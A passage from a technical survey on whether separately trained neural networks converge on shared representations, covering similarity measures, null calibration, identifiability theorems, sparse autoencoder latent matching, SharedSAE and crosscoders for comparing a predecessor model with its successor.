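P(a) is how often a occurs overall, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If pictures of bread appear near pictures of butter eight times as often as chance would predict, the dot product of their representations is log 8, or about 2.1, plus the constant. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the sentences for bread and butter also occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, so a text network learns the same dot products as an image network.

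Real pictures and sentences don't match up one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their small test, more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and image networks, as one would expect if missing information were part of the reason they disagree. They also note that specialized systems may not converge, and that researchers may cause some of the convergence by preferring systems that resemble people.

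A newer proof covers JEPAs, which are networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view of it. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show that such networks converge if pictures and texts agree on which states of the world to pair up as views of the same thing. They assume unlimited data and a finite world in which no two states produce the same picture or text. By their analysis, a network trained on next-token prediction works like a JEPA with badly chosen views, and it uses part of its representation for peculiarities of its own medium that no rotation can align. The theorem therefore offers little support for convergence in ordinary language models. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) also disputes one of the proofs,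 arguing that it proves nothing.

Some critics accept the measurements but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about. For example, if flattering replies in the training text are nearly always enthusiastic, one network might track flattery and the other enthusiasm, and their activations would still match on almost every input. A developer would have to test replies that are flattering but not enthusiastic to see the difference.

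### Natural abstractions

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a theoretical reason to expect shared concepts. He writes that the information about a system that matters "far away" from it usually fits into a much smaller summary. To predict whether a cup of tea will burn someone's tongue, we need the tea's temperature, not the position of each molecule. Any person or neural network that has to predict such things therefore has reason to use temperature. Wentworth adds that something like this must often be true for science to work the way it does.

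If many kinds of learner settle on the same summaries of the world, a successor should have most of its predecessor's concepts, and people should recognize many of them. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that learners converge in this way from his mathematical account of what an abstraction is. The claim could be true even if that account is wrong.

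A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that people with different languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, even though human brains are much more alike than a brain and an AI system are likely to be. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, but less against the claim that learners share most everyday concepts, such as trees and apples.

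Even the strong form would not imply shared values. In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post about the evidence for the idea, a writer who is evidently Wentworth gives at least an 85% chance that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, but he is less certain that human values themselves are. This matters when one model replaces another, because both may have a clear concept of flattery while only one tends to flatter.

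### Calibrating the scores by shuffling

The measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis have a statistical problem. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for two reasons unrelated to what they represent.

One is width, because wider networks get a higher CKA by chance, as the previous section explained. Nearest-neighbor overlap is much safer, because if each input has k neighbors among n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k / (n − 1), whatever the width.

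The other reason is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best of 1,024 chance scores is higher than the best of the 100 from two 10-layer networks. Deeper networks therefore look more alike just because more pairs are compared.

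Gröger and colleagues correct both errors with a procedure called null calibration:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, using correctly paired inputs, and keep the highest. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network, using the same shuffled order in all its layers. Each picture now has the wrong caption.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and again keep the highest. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 200.
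4. Sort the 200 shuffled results and T together from lowest to highest, and take the value 95% of the way up. This is the threshold τ.
5. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Suppose a pair of small networks and a pair of large networks both have a raw score of 0.6. If the threshold is 0.2 for the small pair and 0.5 for the large pair, the calibrated scores are 0.5 and 0.2. Step 3 has to repeat the whole search because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the highest score would reintroduce the depth error.

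Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of one image network and one language model, using the same kind of Wikipedia pictures and captions. For each measure, they checked how closely the scores followed the language models' ranking by ability. The table gives the correlations.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
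| Nearest-neighbor overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, while agreement about near neighbors remains. They found no agreement about the distances between those neighbors. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbors.

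With correlations of 0.45 and 0.39, the data don't rule out a weak global trend. The procedure also assumes that inputs are interchangeable when there is no real relationship, so if the test set contains groups of similar items, such as several captions from one article, the shuffling has to account for those groups. The result concerns images and text. Two language models are trained on the same sort of data and could agree much more closely.

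### Neighbors or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' distinction between local and global similarity is the wrong one. Nearest-neighbor overlap is local, but it also ignores distances and depends only on which inputs are neighbors. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. A difference between the two measures' results could therefore come from either their scope or their use of numerical values.

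To separate them, You and colleagues compared networks using minimum spanning trees, a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. For each pair of networks, they built one tree per network, with 1,023 links connecting 1,024 inputs, and calculated the share of links that appeared in both. After calibration, all 204 pairs of image and language networks agreed more than chance would explain, and agreement generally increased with model size. Pairs with high tree overlap also had high neighbor overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

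They then gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as the two networks disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ, which is unrelated to the threshold in the calibration, sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At those three settings, neighbor overlap fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and tree overlap fell to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

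A stricter rule can only lower the scores, so the drop was inevitable. The scores also rose less clearly with model size, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

Their evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than the correlation of 0.968 suggests. Barring ties, a minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, so the two measures partly count the same links. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. In both papers, neighbors match better than distances do. A successor could therefore keep an apology next to the same few sentences as before while the larger distances change considerably.

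### Agreement about what activations do

The studies above compare where networks place their inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compare the effects that activations have on the output. They use the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier that year. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. This one contains how much each entry of the final layer's activation changes when an entry of an earlier activation changes slightly. Averaged over many texts, it gives each word t a direction at the earlier layer:

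v_t = Jᵀu_t

The model uses the vector u_t at its output to score the word t. On average, adding a small amount of v_t to an activation raises that word's score more than adding the same amount of any other direction. Murphy and Brostow call the geometry of all these directions the model's J-space.

One study compared 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. It tested whether, among 1,456 common words, pairs with similar directions in one model also had similar directions in a model from another family. Debiased CKA, which measures this agreement, averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The output vectors u_t alone scored 0.64, so part of the agreement did not depend on the intermediate layers. Simple statistics about which words occur together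 explained little of the rest, since removing their contribution only lowered the late-layer score to 0.72.

An overall geometry score of 0.78 is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' result. Murphy and Brostow compared language models with one another, corrected for width, and did not search for the best pair of layers. They also found that agreement stopped increasing at about one billion parameters. So language models from different companies can have quite similar global geometry without getting steadily more similar as they grow.

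If two J-spaces differ mainly by a rotation, a rotation fitted on some words should also work for others. For each of 56 model pairings, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 new ones. They steered the receiving model with each new word's rotated direction and measured how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. In the middle layers, these changes had a correlation of 0.78 with those caused by the receiving model's own direction for the word. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation's correlation was 92% as high.

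The agreement extended, more weakly, to 19 image classifiers trained without text. Directions rotated from a language model moved the classifiers' predictions the right way in every pairing, but had less than a quarter of the effect of the classifiers' own directions.

This is stronger evidence for a shared organization than a similarity score alone, because the rotated directions changed what the models did. But the main tests used single words such as "dog" and "elephant", and base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants. Making a model more likely to say "sorry" is different from making it disposed to admit mistakes, and the experiments don't show whether directions for dispositions would match as well.

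### When identical outputs require similar representations

Other researchers study what can be proved about two networks' representations from their outputs alone. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it. A network's weights are not identifiable, since swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the output. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that the final representation is identifiable up to an invertible linear map in a large family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

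In these models, the probability of the next token y after the text x is

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the final-layer activation, g(y) is the output vector for token y, and the sum runs over all possible tokens y′. The theorem has the following conditions:

- Both models have this form, and their final activations have the same length M.
- Both models assign the same probability to every possible token after every possible text.
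- Each model's output vectors are diverse enough. There must be M pairs of tokens for which the M differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent in both models.

The diversity condition requires at least M + 1 tokens. Language models usually satisfy it easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, and its activation vectors have hundreds or low thousands of entries. The XOR networks in the first section don't satisfy the condition, because they have only one output and at least two neurons, which is how some of them can compute the same function with quite different representations.

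The proof is short. Take two tokens, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum at the bottom of the formula cancels. Since both models give the same ratio, taking logarithms gives

(g₁(a) − g₁(b)) · f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b)) · f₂(x)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two models. Write this equation for M suitable pairs of tokens and stack the differences as the columns of two matrices, L₁ and L₂. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x) for every text x. The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so

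f₂(x) = A f₁(x), with A = (L₂ᵀ)⁻¹L₁ᵀ

The same matrix A works for every input, so a linear probe can read from the successor's final layer any property that one can read from the predecessor's. But A may stretch some directions more than others, so CKA might not give these two models a perfect score, although CCA would. The theorem doesn't guarantee that A is a rotation, though Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation worked nearly as well as a general linear map.

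The theorem covers only the layer just before the output. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that extending their own related analysis to earlier layers would first require new identifiability results. This is a serious gap for anyone studying dispositions, since much interpretability work is on the middle layers.

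### Why nearly identical outputs are not enough

No real successor gives exactly the same probabilities as its predecessor. Nielsen and colleagues prove that even when two networks' probabilities are nearly identical, as measured by KL divergence, their representations may not be.

The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the output vectors are the spokes of a wheel, all of length ρ, and each input's activation lies closest to the spoke of its most likely answer. The second model has the same spokes in a different order, and each group of activations moves with its spoke. Every input keeps the same angle to its own spoke but gets different neighbors. For example, "truck" may be next to "ship" in the first model and next to "horse" in the second.

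The models still agree on the most likely answer and disagree on the second most likely. As ρ grows, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 in both models, leaving almost none for the answers they disagree on. Their activations do not become more similar. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between the two models' activations never rose above 0.001.

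Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a final representation of only two dimensions. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while another placed them between automobiles and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean CCA correlation between them was only 0.55. Their KL divergence was above 1.1, so they performed similarly well but did not produce nearly identical outputs. Two dimensions leave little room for arranging ten classes. On artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large language models may be far from the worst case.

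KL divergence misses these differences because it gives little weight to improbable answers. Suppose the predecessor has a one-in-a-million chance of starting to comply with a certain dangerous request, and the successor has a one-in-a-billion chance. This contributes only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, although the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance based on the variation in log-probabilities and prove that the final representations must be similar if this distance is small enough. For their CIFAR-10 networks, the distance was too large to guarantee similarity.

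A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, applies this to distillation, which makes a successor by training a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher". The paper shows that a student trained to minimize KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities, preserved these concepts better. The experiments used artificial data and images, so they don't show how large the effect is in language models.

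A developer who gives both models the same tests has much less information than any of these theorems assume. The tests cover a limited set of prompts and usually record one answer to each, not the probability of every alternative. Two models can therefore get the same test results and still have different representations.

In the dangerous-request example, 10,000 trials would probably show no compliance from either model. Over a billion such requests, the predecessor would start to comply about a thousand times and the successor about once. A developer with access to both models could compare the two probabilities directly, but only for prompts and answers that someone had thought to check.

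## Can the features of separately trained sparse autoencoders be matched?

The scores and theorems so far concern whole representations. To check whether a successor still has a particular feature, such as one for apologizing, researchers can train an SAE on each model and look for pairs of latents that respond to the same inputs.

### Two ways to pair latents

Like neurons, the latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so researchers first need a measure of how alike two latents are.

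To match latents between SAEs of different models, researchers usually compare their activity. They run both models on the same text, record how active each latent is at each token, and compute the correlation between every latent in one SAE and every latent in the other. Two SAEs of the same model have their vectors in the same activation space, so researchers can instead compare the vectors' directions using cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

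Suppose that three latents in each SAE have these correlations:

| Predecessor's latent | Successor's latent 1 | Successor's latent 2 | Successor's latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Regret | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| French | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Many-to-one matching pairs each of the predecessor's latents with its best match, even if another latent is already paired with the same one. Apology and regret both match latent 1, French matches latent 3, and latent 2 has no match.

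One-to-one matching pairs each latent with at most one other and selects the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Pairing apology with latent 1 leaves latent 2 for regret, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.9. Pairing apology with latent 2 and regret with latent 1 gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3, so the algorithm selects this matching even though apology is more similar to latent 1.

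Many-to-one matching makes sense if the successor's SAE has merged two latents into one. One-to-one matching stops a single broad latent from counting as the match for many lost ones, but if the two SAEs are the same size, it also gives every latent a partner, however poor the fit. With either method, researchers need to set a minimum similarity for a match.

### Matching across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents whose activity was correlated. They did not expect two SAEs to contain all the same latents, but they hypothesized that the matching latents are arranged similarly in both models. For example, the latent for "king" would have the same relation to the latent for "queen" in both.

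They compared eight pairs of models, including Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. After finding each latent's most correlated partner, they filtered the pairs in three ways:

- They dropped pairs that responded mostly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens.
- They kept a pair only if the five tokens that activated each latent most had at least one word in common.
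- They removed many-to-one pairs.

This usually left about 20% of the pairs. They then stacked the decoder vectors of the paired latents as the rows of two matrices and used SVCCA and RSA to compare them. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Some uneven stretching leaves SVCCA unchanged but alters the distances that RSA compares, so the paired latents probably line up much better after a general linear map than after a rotation.

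Middle layers matched best, and the first layer of each model matched no better than chance. For layer 25 of the two Llama models, the SVCCA score was 0.3 on the 7% of pairs that remained after filtering.

Lan and colleagues also used keyword searches to find groups of latents on a common subject, and compared these groups. The table gives the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each comparison.

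| Group | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Random pairing within a group gave average scores between 0.05 and 0.17. Every group scored significantly higher than that except countries in the Gemma models. The high scores for emotions are encouraging, but they come from only 24 latents in the Pythia models and 35 in the Gemma models. The keywords were words such as "rage", so these latents may track language about emotions and have no effect on how the model treats people.

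The results describe the pairs that passed the filters and give little information about the other 80%. The text was also short, at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in the main comparisons. A latent active on one token in 100,000 would probably never be active in such a sample, so it could not be matched. Because the method compares activity token by token, Lan and colleagues used only models that split text into tokens the same way.

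### The same model with a different seed

Matching assumes that an SAE finds the features its model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training several SAEs on the same activations from a single model, in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights.

They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, and called the rest orphans.

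Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

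Orphans had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on their latents were more consistent than those that keep only the k largest latents. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

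### When a latent seems to be missing from the successor

If two SAEs of the same model share only 30% of their latents, comparing the model with itself in this way would leave 70% of its latents unmatched. Finding no match for a latent in the successor is therefore weak evidence that the model changed.

Suppose the predecessor's SAE has a latent for admitting mistakes and the successor's SAE has no similar latent. The successor may have lost the feature, its SAE may have divided the same activations differently, or a more specific latent may have absorbed part of the feature's direction.

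The developer can estimate the risk of a false alarm by training 20 more SAEs on the predecessor. If the latent reappears in 19 of them, its absence from the successor's SAE is surprising. If it reappears in only 6, a new SAE would lack it about 70% of the time even if the model hadn't changed. The developer would then need to train several SAEs on the successor too. If the model hadn't changed, the chance that ten of them would all lack the latent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The developer could instead fit a probe for admitting mistakes on the successor's activations, which takes less compute and doesn't depend on how an SAE divides those activations.

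### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this kind of reliability for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. For latent i in one SAE, they computed

p̂ᵢ = (number of the other SAEs with a decoder vector at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

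The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This is more encouraging than the result for Llama 3 8B, but GPT-2 and its SAEs were smaller, and the test used only decoder vectors.

Unstable latents also mattered less on ordinary text. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less. Many unstable latents responded to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

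As with CKA, however, an average over ordinary text can hide the importance of a rarely active latent that affects refusal.

The unstable latents were not just noise, because different SAEs seemed to describe the same region of activation space with different vectors. Suppose that one SAE has the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that another has

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

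No vector in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the second. With a matching threshold of 0.7, all three latents in the first set would seem to be missing from the second SAE, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

In the GPT-2 SAEs, the unstable vectors occupied a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and they spanned approximately the same subspace from one seed to another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features. They confined 20 of the features to a plane and let the other 80 point in any direction of a 32-dimensional space. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small subspace can therefore cause instability, but it may not explain every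 unstable latent in a real model.

A developer could therefore compare the subspaces spanned by groups of related latents before concluding that a single latent has disappeared. This also fits Lan and colleagues' finding that groups of latents had similar arrangements even though many single latents had no good match.

Another experiment used an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore not evidence that a latent would reappear with another seed.

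Latents can be made more stable, but the methods have drawbacks. In SAEs with the ‖z‖₁ penalty, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for SAEs that keep the k largest latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that reappeared most often to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

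### Does more data help?

In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on much less data (5, 25 and 50 million tokens) and matched their latents to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. The first two columns are for BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active across a batch of tokens. Strict matches meet Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared latents.

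| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner by encoder and decoder | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

After 25 to 50 million training tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference did, but most of their latents still had no strict match. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether individual latents are reproducible. Two latents paired by both vectors can also respond to different inputs. In one such pair with moderate similarity, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

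The match rates may even overstate how often features match between SAEs that start from different seeds. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

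Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents of two SAEs become the same as the amount of data grows, provided that training reaches the best possible solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of its latents. The solution isn't unique if two sets of vectors, like those in the example above, rebuild the activations equally well. In that case, more data can't determine which set an SAE will learn.

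### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching by training a single SAE on several models, so that latent 500 is the same latent for all of them. Crosscoders, the subject of the next section, are one version of this that has a separate decoder for each model.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder and decoder but a common set of latents. A training step works as follows:

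1. Choose one model at random and run its encoder on its activations for a batch of images.
2. Keep the k largest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero.
3. Use every model's decoder to rebuild that model's own activations from these latents.
4. Add up the reconstruction errors, and update the chosen model's encoder and decoder to reduce the total.

A latent that helps reconstruct only one model's activations lowers the total reconstruction error less than a latent that helps reconstruct all the models' activations, so training favors shared latents.

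Thasarathan and colleagues applied the method to three image networks: DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. Training a dictionary of 6,144 latents took about three days on one GPU. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three networks, including latents for colors, curves and dog faces. Among roughly the 100 most important latents, when one network activated a latent, the others activated it on the same part of the image 50% to 80% of the time. A few latents were active almost only in DinoV2 and responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects, possibly because DinoV2 learned from different views of the same image.

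The comparison with ordinary SAEs is harder to interpret. Only 23% to 38% of the shared latents had a match with cosine similarity above 0.5 in an SAE trained on one network alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. However, they used random vectors as their baseline and did not compare two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds, which might not have matched much better.

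### SharedSAE

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary on four language models from different developers: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. These models split text into tokens differently. For example, one may keep "1989" as a single token and another may split it into "198" and "9". SharedSAE extends each model's window of tokens until all the windows contain the same text, then uses the activation at the last token of each window.

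Every model has its own encoder and decoder for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. Half of the time during training, the models choose together which 128 latents to use:

chosen latents = the 128 largest entries of Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

Here aₘ is the vector of latent activations from model m's encoder. Dividing by its norm gives each model equal weight in selecting latents. Without this step, Gemma had 93% of the weight in one test because its activations were much larger than the other models'. In the other half of training, latents are selected using one random model alone, so that researchers can later use the SAE with a single model. The loss sums the errors in reconstructing all four models' activations from each model's latents.

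When each model chose alone, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on one model each. Ognev and colleagues also measured how strongly a latent's activity in one model correlated with its activity in another:

| Latents compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs of different models, best match | 0.45 |
| Separate SAEs of one model with different seeds, best match | 0.77 |
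| The same SharedSAE latent in different models | 0.79 |

In the first two rows, latents matched much less well between models than between seeds. Seed dependence therefore can't account for the whole mismatch, although the second row is based on one pair of SAEs for Qwen3. Universal SAEs did worse on this test, with a median correlation of zero in Ognev and colleagues' own version of the method.

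SharedSAE's high correlation comes partly from its training, which rewards latents that help reconstruct the activations of all four models. The researchers therefore also tested properties that training did not directly reward. Descriptions written for a latent in one model usually fitted the other models too. The latents' effects on output were less consistent, with scores for these effects having a correlation of only 0.48 between models. A shared latent may therefore respond to the same text in two models but affect their outputs differently.

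Most latents that seemed specific to one model turned out to be shared or very rare. Ognev and colleagues found 1,397 such latents in a sample of 20,000 tokens. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 305 remained specific, 497 were shared, and the rest were too rare to classify. They then took 66 specific latents whose activity showed little or no measurable correlation with the other models and examined the raw encoder responses, without the limit of 128. Only 24 responded in just one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

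The four models may have more features of their own than SharedSAE has latents for. Training favors shared latents, so a feature found in only one model may have received no latent and be part of the variance that SharedSAE leaves unexplained.

Researchers can also add a successor to the dictionary later by freezing the dictionary and training only a new encoder and decoder, which took 45 to 67 minutes on one GPU in the timed runs. When they added Gemma 3, SharedSAE explained 98% as much variance as an SAE trained on Gemma alone, compared with 69% for a linear alignment in the style of Atlas-Alignment. The original dictionary took about four hours to train on one GPU and has as many parameters as four separate SAEs, so most of the savings come from not having to relabel the latents for each model. SharedSAE has not been tested on large models or in languages other than English.

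A dictionary built from base models fit Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which Meta trained further to act as an assistant, as well as the model's own SAE did. A developer could therefore reuse the old feature descriptions for the new model. But the test used educational web pages, and the good fit doesn't indicate how differently the assistant and the base model respond to a user's request.

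## How does a crosscoder sort shared features from those only one model has?

A crosscoder computes a latent's activity from both models' activations together, whereas SharedSAE can compute it from one model's activations alone. The crosscoder then uses that activity to rebuild each model's activations separately. If a latent helps rebuild only one model's activations, researchers take this as a sign that only that model has the feature.

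### One code and two decoders

An SAE turns an activation h into a sparse vector z and rebuilds h from it. To compare a predecessor A with its successor B, researchers run both models on the same text and give the crosscoder both activations at each token, h_A and h_B. Leaving out constant offsets in the decoders, it computes

z = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A z, ĥ_B = D_B z

There is only one z, so each latent has the same activity for both models at every token. But each latent has a decoder vector for each model, d_A and d_B. It can add a long vector to one model's rebuilt activation and a short one, or none, to the other's. The training loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

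loss = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ z (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

The sum runs over all latents. An ordinary SAE fixes the lengths of its decoder vectors at 1, which stops training from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate. In a crosscoder, researchers leave the lengths free because they want to compare them, and they prevent the same problem by including the lengths in the penalty.

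Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced this design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). It penalizes the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths. If those lengths are 1 and 0.05, removing the short vector lowers the penalty by 0.05. That is forty times the reduction of about 0.00125 that would result from treating the two vectors as one long vector and penalizing its length, √(‖d_A‖² + ‖d_B‖²). The sum therefore pushes a decoder vector to zero when the latent is of little use to that model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, that penalizing the single long vector doesn't produce exclusive latents.

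### Reading the decoder lengths

The relative decoder norm puts the comparison of lengths on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_B‖ − ‖d_A‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖))

If a latent's decoder vector has length 1.0 in the successor and 0.05 in the predecessor, then Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975, which researchers interpret as "only in the fine-tuned model". Equal lengths give Δ = 0.5. Minder and colleagues, who compared base models with the chat models made from them, call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base decoder vector up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector.

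*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a different formula, dividing one length by the sum of both, which gives 0.952 for the same latent. Minder and colleagues' cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.83 on that scale, so a cutoff from one paper can't be applied directly to another's results. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed cutoff by fitting a statistical model to the distribution of values to estimate the boundaries between groups.

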